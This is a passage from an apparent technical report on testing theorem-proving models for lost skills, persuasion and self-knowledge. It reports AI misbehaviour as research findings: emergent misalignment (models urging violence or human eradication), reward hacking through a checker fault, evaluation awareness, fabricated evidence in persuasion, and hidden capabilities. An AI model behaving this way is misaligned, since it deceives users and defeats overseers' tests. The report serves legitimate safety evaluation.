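The tester reads the 120 losses and finds that the scoring software couldn't read 70 of the answers. After reformatting, 50 of those 70 are correct, which raises the prover's score to 360 out of 500, or 72%, and removes more than half of the apparent drop. That leaves 70 losses and 30 gains. If training had made no difference, these 100 changes should have split about evenly, give or take 5 or 10, so a 70–30 split is strong evidence of a real decline.

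The tester has to reformat the starting model's unreadable answers in the same way, or the comparison will favor the prover. If another language model does the reformatting, it should be given only the reply, not the question, because it may otherwise solve the problem itself.

Multiple-choice questions need a further correction, because a lucky guess before training can turn into an unlucky one afterwards. With k options, a model that guesses at random will be wrong k − 1 times for each time it is right. If its accuracy is a<sub>pre</sub> before training and a<sub>post</sub> afterwards, its lucky guesses before training make up about (1 − a<sub>pre</sub>)/(k − 1) of the questions. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to luck as

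F<sub>chance</sub> = (1 − a<sub>pre</sub>)/(k − 1) × (1 − a<sub>post</sub>)

and subtract it from F. The correction to BT works out the same. If the 500 questions had four options each, the original scores would give 0.2/3 × 0.38, or about 2.5%. That is about 13 questions, which leaves 107 losses and 17 gains. Harmon and colleagues' own example, a drop from 80% to 70% with four options, should come to 8% by this formula, although they give about 6%.

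The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question answered at random before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards, but the model will often answer the same question at random again. Suppose training changes nothing, and the model always answers 367 questions correctly and picks at random on the other 133. About 33 of the random answers will be correct. If the model picks at random again after training, it will get about 25 of those 33 wrong. The formula predicts only 7, so the corrected count would show 18 forgotten answers even though the model hasn't changed. The simplest remedy is to run the starting model twice and count how many answers change.

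These are some of Harmon and colleagues' results after their correction, as a percentage of all questions:

| Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (programming) | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (mathematics) | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| OpenMath2 8B (mathematics) | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| QwQ 32B (general reasoning) | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

The programming model's losses and gains nearly cancel out, so an average would have shown almost no change. Qwen2.5-Math lost more, including 20% in the liberal arts, and OpenMath2 failed over half of the questions its predecessor answered correctly. These two math models are the closest in the study to a prover, and their losses support the view that narrow mathematical training can do a lot of harm. But Harmon and colleagues count any failure to produce the right answer as forgetting, so some of the knowledge may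 remain in the models.

### Tests of instruction following and conversation

The test has to suit the starting model, even if it is easy for the best models of late 2026. It may miss a moderate decline if the starting model gets nearly everything right, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong has almost no room to score lower after training. A starting score of 60% to 85% leaves room for the score to rise or fall. Using a test that is hard for the leading models matters more when developers build a prover from one of them.

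IFEval, which several of the earlier experiments used, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. It was sensitive enough to detect the losses that Cheng and colleagues found. But its prompts have been public since 2023, so a recent model may well have trained on them or on close imitations. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that once developers aim for a particular benchmark, scores tend either to approach the maximum, as they did on the general-knowledge test MMLU, or to rise without similar gains on other tasks. IFEval is still useful for comparison with older results, but it shouldn't be the main test of a new prover.

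Models still don't follow instructions reliably. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) scores reaching a goal separately from obeying instructions along the way. Recent models did so well on the first score that it hardly distinguished them, but on the second, several capable models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, were roughly 20 to 30 points below the best. A prover might show a similar gap, since its training rewards a valid proof and usually nothing else.

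*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) cites two newer tests that would suit a prover. AdvancedIF grades replies against a rubric, a list of what a good reply should do, so it can cover instructions that no simple program could check. *One Battle after Another* tests instruction following over several turns of conversation, and its tasks evolve, which should make them harder to memorize.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of simple questions that leading models sometimes get wrong. Its constraint-satisfaction category has 52 text prompts that require a model to hold back the output it would naturally give, for example by avoiding something or using an unusual format. A prover with a strong habit of writing Lean should find this hard even if it understands every word of the prompt. Each question takes a single turn, so the test can't measure a whole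 conversation.

Many of its other questions involve pictures, which a text-only prover can't process. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 228 of the 544 prompts contain only text. Google DeepMind keeps 432 prompts private, which protects them from contamination but means outside testers can freely run only 112.

SimpleBench also tests ordinary language, with over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, social sense and trick wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The website has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. The test now leaves the leading models little room to improve, but it may still be useful for a prover trained from an older model.

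Reading some conversations is still necessary, even with these tests. In a good multi-turn question, the right answer to a later message depends on an earlier one. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy, discuss something else for three turns and then ask for a dessert recipe. If the model suggests almond cake, it has lost track of the allergy, even if its reply is fluent.

Each reply in such a conversation affects the next, which can exaggerate the damage. If a prover writes Lean in its first turn, that Lean stays in the context for every later turn, and the prover will probably write more. The tester can rerun the conversation using the starting model's replies for the early turns, so that the prover writes only the last reply. If the prover does well in this version but badly when it writes every reply, it can still follow a conversation, and the problem is how it starts one.

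### Tests of planning

Many planning tests use a formal language called PDDL, which describes the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. This is a description of loading a box into a truck:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?box ?truck ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?box ?place)
                     (at ?truck ?place))
  :effect (and (in ?box ?truck)
               (not (at ?box ?place))))
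```

A box can be loaded into a truck only if both are in the same place. Afterwards, the box is in the truck and no longer at that place. A program can step through a model's plan and check that each action is allowed and that the plan reaches the goal, which makes planning almost as easy to score as a Lean proof.

PlanBench was an early test of this kind. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarizes research from that period on whether language models could write and check simple plans. Researchers found that models were bad at correcting their own plans and that step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Those findings are about much older models. PlanBench is worth running to compare a prover with published results, but not as the main evidence about a model built in 2026.

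Translating goals into PDDL, one part of the task, has also become easy. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. A test like this could reveal a severe loss of language understanding, but not a modest one. It also covers only translation, so it doesn't measure whether the model can find a plan.

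*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a more adjustable test called NL-PDDL-Bench. The model turns a plain-language description into a full planning problem, and planning software checks whether the result works. The number of objects can vary, so a tester could choose a number that the starting model handles about 75% of the time and use it for every version of the model. As models improve, the tester can add objects.

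PDDL results could still be misleading because a prover has had unusual amounts of practice with a formal language. It might do well because it is good at strict notation, or badly because it slips into Lean. To separate planning from notation, the tester could give each problem twice, once in PDDL and once in English, with the English answer written as numbered steps. The same program could check both answers after someone converts the English steps to the same format. If the prover fails in only one version, notation is probably the problem.

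The tests should also ask the model to repair faulty plans. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to repair proofs from Lean's error messages, and a planning problem can have the same structure. The tester gives the model a faulty plan and an error message, such as "the truck was not at the depot in step 4." If proof training teaches a general repair skill, and not only how to repair Lean proofs, the prover should do better than its starting model on this task, even if it is worse at writing plans from scratch.

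Tests of realistic work are among the hardest. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. A test this hard leaves stronger models plenty of room to improve, but most starting models for provers would already score near the bottom. We would learn very little from a drop from 3% to 2% after training.

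Testers should save every reply from the model, whichever tests they choose. Huan's and Cheng's groups got very different ACPBench scores for the same base model, and finding out why would require the replies.

### Best performance and reliable performance

A prover that chats normally only half the time can chat, but nobody would choose it as a chatbot. Two different scores describe this situation. The first, pass@4, counts a success if at least one of four attempts is right. The other, pass<sup>4</sup>, requires all four to be right. If a model has the same chance p of success each time, and the attempts are independent, then

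pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>4</sup>  and  pass<sup>4</sup> = p<sup>4</sup>

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.01% |

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure the difference between a model's best and reliable performance. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants, and their strictest score requires a model to succeed on a whole family across repeated attempts. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and could solve every family at their best, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. The gap between best and reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across models.

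The same two scores can help distinguish between the views about provers. If proof training has removed an ability, both should fall. If it has given the prover a strong habit of writing Lean without removing the ability, reliable performance should fall sharply and best performance should fall less. A prover that chatted properly in one attempt out of ten would almost never pass the strict test, but it would succeed at least once in four attempts about a third of the time, and more often with more attempts.

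A prover's best performance matters more for judging whether it could ever mislead an operator, while its reliability matters more for discussing proofs with it. Best-of-four scores are no use for multiple-choice questions, however, because a model that guesses at random four times among four options will be right at least once on about 68% of them.

### When training changes what a model tends to do

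A prover could keep all its abilities through training and still develop different tendencies. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model, when asked questions unrelated to programming, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

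The model hadn't become less able to answer those questions, and narrow training alone wasn't enough to cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Ordinary Lean proofs are more like the secure code, so this work gives no reason to expect that honest proof training will make a model hostile to people. It does show that a comparison that only scores answers as right or wrong could miss an important change.

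The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. They also note that the original study's most quoted result, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

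Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete sentences, such as one that begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model ended it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. This method suits provers unusually well because a model can complete a sentence without following instructions or using a chat template. The same test therefore works for a base model, a chat model and perhaps a prover.

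They also saved a copy of each model every five steps. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, and its behavior on other questions got worse only after that. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. If provers behave similarly, a test halfway through training could miss a change that appears by the end. The best way to find it would be to test copies saved late in training, after proof scores have levelled off.

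Domingues and colleagues offer a way to distinguish changed tendencies from lost abilities. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They compare each model with the same model before fine-tuning. For nearly every harmful training set, they also train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general. For a prover, a comparable control might be the same starting model given an equal amount of training on ordinary mathematics.

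EMERGE scores each reply for coherence and excludes incoherent replies from the rate of bad behavior. This prevents a Lean theorem from passing as a safe answer, but it can leave very few replies to measure. Suppose a prover answers 400 questions, 380 in Lean and 20 in English, and 2 of the English answers are harmful. The harmful rate is 10% of the coherent replies but 0.5% of all replies. Neither figure means much without the other, and 20 replies are too few for a reliable rate.

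Provers could plausibly undergo this kind of change through reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which models that learned reward hacking became misaligned even though their training data contained nothing harmful. A prover could learn something similar if it found a fault in its checker, like the one Kripner and Straka found in Lean REPL. The effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-32B, the starting model of the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, so the danger may be small for provers of that size. A developer who discovers that a prover has exploited such a fault should still test copies of the prover saved before and after the exploit began, as well as correcting the checker.

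## How to test persuasion and self-knowledge

Most planning and knowledge questions have the same right answer for every model. Persuasion has no answer key, because an argument succeeds only if it changes somebody's mind. Questions about self-knowledge have right answers, but these differ between models and change with proof training. For example, the right answer to "Can you prove this theorem?" might be no before training and yes afterwards.

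Both abilities are also hard to measure in a prover because the usual tests are conversational. A prover that answers everything in Lean would score close to zero on them, regardless of its ability in English.

No one seems to have published a persuasion trial or a self-knowledge test of a specialized prover. The closest evidence is that Liang and colleagues got Kimina-Prover to write good solutions in English, and that Chung and colleagues restored Goedel-Prover-V2's function calling with 100 examples. These results suggest that a tester could get a prover to take such tests, but they don't show how well it would do. For now, testers have to borrow methods from research on general models.

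### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomized trial. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. Software then assigns each person at random either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings:

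effect = ȳ<sub>model</sub> − ȳ<sub>control</sub>

If people who talked to the model finish with an average rating of 58 and the control group finishes at 50, the effect is 8 points. The control group lets researchers separate the model's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The first ratings make the estimate more precise, since people's final opinions depend heavily on their starting ones.

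Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three studies of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model. These models are old now, but the trials are still a good guide to what makes a model persuasive:

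| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Prompt that tells the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of 12 replies (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | 0.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

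Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, then used it to choose among replies. This raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference.

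General models have since overtaken skilled human persuaders, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. But when the models were held to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experiment's conditions.

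### Why a prover could score too low

Before the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each of their open models on 100,000 ordinary dialogues so that it could hold a conversation. A prover may have lost that skill, so a persuasion trial that used it as released would mostly measure whether it writes in English.

A fairer trial would give the prover and its starting model the same chat training and then compare them. If they were equally persuasive, proof training would have done no lasting harm to this ability, even if the released prover performed badly. Chat training on 100,000 dialogues would be small compared with the roughly 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics used to train Goedel-Prover-V2. But that many dialogues can still teach a model much that it never knew, so the tester should also try 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to see how quickly the ability returns.

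Choosing among replies takes even fewer resources, because it doesn't change the persuading model's weights. If a prover writes a sensible English reply in one attempt out of ten, 12 attempts will include at least one about 72% of the time. A released prover could therefore score near zero alone but noticeably higher with a selector. Part of that higher score would come from the selector, so the tester should also test the starting model with it. The Llama models that gained from the selector could already chat, so we don't know whether a prover would gain as much.

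Forgetting many facts does not necessarily make a prover safe either, because a prover that can still write fluent English might invent its evidence. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had made things up was only 0.05.

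### Cost and ethics

A trial needs many people because opinions vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ<sup>2</sup> / d<sup>2</sup>

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the final ratings after adjusting for the first ones. If σ is 20 points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 700 people per group. At £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid in 2026, 20 minutes of each person's time costs £4, so two groups would cost about £5,700. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would cost four times as much, and every further version of the prover needs its own group.

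Participants who drop out can distort the result. Someone who comments on immigration and gets a Lean theorem in reply will probably leave, and those who stay may be unusually patient. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by assuming that dropouts had kept their original opinions, and the same check would suit tests of a prover.

The trials also risk leaving people with false beliefs. In 2025, GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when the prompt told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Participants had agreed to take part and received an explanation at the end. The effects also fade. In the 2026 experiments, a change of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. But a prover could pose a further risk if proof training has weakened its refusals, so a tester should read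 many of its conversations with simulated users before any real person talks to it.

Testers should also think about what they publish. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported this research, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use them with the ratings to help train a more persuasive model.

Formal statements may be a better subject than political opinions for testing a prover's persuasion. An operator has more reason to worry that a prover will talk a reviewer into accepting the wrong formal statement, an error the kernel can't detect. In a trial, each reviewer could read an informal requirement and a formal statement, rate the chance that they match, discuss them with a model that argues that they do, and rate them again. Half the statements would be wrong, and some of the wrong ones could come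 from the 291 faulty statements that contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected.

Suppose reviewers' average confidence starts at 50% for both correct and wrong statements, and finishes at 80% for the correct ones and 70% for the wrong ones. The model has helped them a little to tell the two apart, but has also raised their confidence in wrong statements by 20 points. A trial that used only correct statements would have made the model look like a very good teacher. A trial with both kinds would be easier to run ethically than a political one, because the reviewers can learn the right answers at the end, but qualified reviewers would cost more than £12 an hour.

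### Using a model as the judge

A language model could read the conversations and estimate how persuasive they are for almost nothing. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' reactions to arguments with people's and found only slight agreement. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

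where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, these values correspond to agreeing between 54% and 59% of the time. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, and they were more swayed than people by formatting. A judge with these habits might overrate a prover that lays out its arguments like a proof.

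*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a better result. Its judge scored replies from real online debates, some of which had changed the other person's view. The judge did well on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

These findings are compatible, because a judge can rank arguments well and still be wrong about whether a particular person will change their mind. The selector in the 2025 trials also made the Llama models more persuasive to real people, so a model trained on human reactions can evidently learn something about those reactions. A judge is useful for finding the prompt and the amount of chat training that bring out a prover's best arguments, but the size of the persuasive effect still has to be measured with people.

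### The parts of self-knowledge

Self-knowledge includes knowing facts about oneself, predicting one's own behavior, judging how likely one is to be right, and recognizing when one is being tested. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which uses several tasks to measure a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Later that year, in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior and then tested them on this dataset. The models improved on a task that required predicting their own tokens, but not consistently on the others. A single score for self-knowledge would therefore hide differences between these abilities, especially in a prover, which could plausibly lose one and keep another.

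### Facts about itself

The simplest test of self-knowledge is to ask a prover what it is and who made it, but the correct answer is less obvious. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B began as Qwen3-32B, so if it says it is Qwen, made by Alibaba, it has kept its starting model's identity. It could hardly give the name Goedel-Prover unless its developers had put that name in the training data or the prompt. A tester should separately count replies that name Qwen, name Goedel-Prover, give a wrong name, or give no name.

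The starting model needs the same test, because general models can also fail to identify themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the non-reasoning models could not clearly identify themselves, while four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

It is worth asking a model the same question about itself many times, to see how much its answers vary as well as how accurate they are. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures how often models fine-tuned on narrow, harmful datasets name their true developer, and how many distinct kinds of answer they give. Most of the models' answers became less accurate and more varied, so the models seemed to have lost a stable identity without gaining a new one. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code, looked almost normal until the prompt told it to respond in a Python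 string. A similar change of format might work on a prover. Lean files can contain comments in English, and a prover might answer a question inside a comment that it wouldn't answer in a chat.

A model's strange answer about its identity may also not be specific to how it represents itself. One fine-tuned model in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) answered "Hitler" when asked who it was, but was just as likely to give that answer when a user asked, "Who am I?" If a prover answers that it is Lean 4, the tester should check whether it gives the same answer about the user.

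### Predicting its own behavior

Models can sometimes describe their own habits without having been told about them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of particular behavior. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure," though its training hadn't included such statements. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on wrong answers to trivia questions, then reversed the change. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did.

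An equivalent question for a prover would be, "If someone greets you, will you reply in English or in Lean?" The tester can then greet it and check whether the prediction was right. One answer isn't enough. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that a fine-tuned model might admit to bad behavior in one reply and make excuses for it in another.

A correct prediction may also come from general knowledge about AI models rather than self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tried to separate the two by having a second model make the same predictions. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, such as the second character of its reply to a prompt or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They then trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8%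 of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

This suggests that each model had some access to itself that the other lacked. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training might differ in this way without real introspection. The ability was limited. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they failed to predict behavior that involved a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer under pressure.

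Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used broader questions and got a much more negative result. They measured how often models caved to pressure, broke rules, lied and so on in different situations, and compared these rates with several kinds of prediction:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
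| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it made harmful behavior sound rarer. Newer and larger models didn't do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while reading one prompt, like the next word of its reply, but has no internal record of how often it does something across many prompts. That would explain why Binder and colleagues succeeded with short replies.

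A tester who asks a prover about its own behavior should also ask it how a typical Lean prover would behave, and ask other provers about themselves. For a prover, these controls matter at least as much as the original question. If the prover's answers about itself match its behavior no better than the other answers do, it has some knowledge of provers but not necessarily of itself.

### Confidence about proofs

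Confidence is probably the easiest part of self-knowledge to test, because Lean can check whether a prover was right to be confident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this in a general model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. Of these, 87 turned out to be clearly stated and still open. The model's average forecast for those 87 was 61.7%, but it settled 9 (10.3%).

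The model's forecasts were far too high, but they were somewhat informative. The AUROC was 0.714, so a randomly chosen conjecture that the model settled had about a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that it didn't. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

The Brier score combines both aspects of a forecast:

B = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

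Here p<sub>i</sub> is the forecast for problem i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. The model scored 0.351, where lower is better. A forecast of 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093, but would not have helped anyone choose which one to work on.

The calibration results in *TCSAlgBench* (2026) can mislead in a similar way. On 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only about 2%, far lower than most of the other models. But a verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so it could have achieved this by giving nearly every proof a very low chance of being correct. AUROC is a better first measure of whether a prover can pick out the theorems it will prove.

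The timing of the forecast also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their performance on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. They turned off the models' reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report how it went. All the models were overconfident, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

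### A test of proof prediction

A prover could lose its identity and still predict well which theorems it can prove. Its name comes from chat training, which most proof training doesn't repeat, while its predictions could come from the same patterns it uses to write proofs. An experiment by Binder and colleagues supports this. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior by training it on 1,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which asked for predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

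However, a proof is a long output, and their models failed on long replies. A prover may have to judge a theorem by how familiar it looks, without working out its proof in advance.

A tester could first let the prover attempt each of several hundred theorems 32 times and record how often it succeeds. Chung and colleagues found that the starting model, Qwen3-32B, proved 14.3% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, while the finished Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 87.7%. Because of this gap, a fair comparison needs a different set of theorems for each model, chosen so that it proves about half of them.

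The tester would then ask for forecasts in separate runs, so that the question can't interfere with the proofs. This seems sensible because English hints badly affected the Goedel provers that Yuan and colleagues tested. The question can stay close to Lean. For example, *VERITAS* (2026) gives a prompt that shows a model partial Lean proofs and asks only for a list of numbers, each the probability that a proof can be finished in a few more steps. If the prover can't do that, the tester can give it two theorems and ask it to prove one. Its choice is a kind of forecast that requires no English. The tester must repeat the test with the theorems in the opposite order, in case the prover always picks the first.

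A good forecast could still come from noticing that some theorems are hard for everyone. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, offer a way around this. They found that provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can prove one version of a theorem nearly every time and almost never prove an equivalent version. The changes can be as slight as a different order of arguments or different notation, like this:

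```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x > 1) : x ^ 2 > 1 := by sorry
example (x : ℝ) (h : 1 < x) : 1 < x ^ 2 := by sorry
```

The two versions are the same problem to a mathematician. If a prover solves only one, mathematical difficulty can't explain why, so a forecaster has to know something about provers, and perhaps about this one in particular, to predict the result.

Suppose a tester finds 200 pairs in which the prover usually proves one version and rarely the other, and asks it to pick the version it will prove. Guessing would give 100 correct picks, plus or minus about 7, so 140 would be clearly better than chance. The tester should then ask other provers about the same pairs, and train a second model on the prover's results for different theorems. If the second model also gets 140 right, the prover's weaknesses follow a pattern that other models can learn. The prover's forecasts would still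 be useful to an operator, but they wouldn't be evidence of introspection. The tester can also compare the prover with a specialized predictor, such as the model in *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which was trained to estimate how many steps remain in a Lean proof and was right 75.8% of the time.

The same data can reveal self-knowledge that is out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, the training also changed that behavior, so the models' self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before. A prover's forecasts might likewise still reflect what its starting model, Qwen3-32B, could do. One test is to compare its forecasts for theorems that it usually proves and Qwen3-32B almost never does with its forecasts for theorems that neither model can prove. If the first group's forecasts are no higher, the prover's self-knowledge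 probably predates its proof training.

### Recognizing a test

General models can often detect when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with model size. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

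Nearly everything in a prover's training resembles a test, so it might label any request a test. It would then be right about every benchmark problem without being able to distinguish one from other requests. A tester therefore needs two sets of theorems in the same format, one from benchmarks and one from people's unfinished projects, and should check how well the prover tells them apart.

A tester can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish the two sets without requiring the prover to answer in words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it examined represented tests and real use differently at some layers. A probe might only be detecting differences in notation or subject, so the tester should try it on benchmarks and projects it wasn't trained on. The tester should also train a probe on the starting model to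 see whether proof training made the distinction sharper.

A prover may recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, and another that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. To check a prover, the tester can present the same theorems both as benchmark problems and as part of someone's project, then compare the prover's success rates, tool use and anything it writes besides the proofs.

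## Whether tests can set an upper limit on latent capabilities

One sensible conversation is enough to establish that a prover can converse. If a test fails to produce one, the tester has learned only that a particular combination of prompt, tools, training and luck didn't work. An operator who wants to run a prover with light supervision needs to know that no combination would work, or at least none that matters in practice.

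### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper one. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out a model's best performance. If p(m) is the model's success rate under method m, its capability is the best rate that any method achieves:

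C = max<sub>m</sub> p(m)

Each test proves that C is at least p(m), but C could always be higher under a method that nobody has tried.

Their best example comes from computer security. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's work and its access to tools. With the new scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the overflows in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

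What counts as a method also matters. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a tester who wants a model to translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

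Fine-tuning makes it much harder to set an upper limit on latent capabilities. With enough training, almost any large network could learn to chat, so a limit is useful to an operator only if it applies to a stated amount of training effort.

A failure is still evidence, and sometimes it's good evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a probability q that a prover has some ability, and that the tester's methods would reveal the ability with probability d if it were there. After the methods fail, the probability that the prover has the ability is

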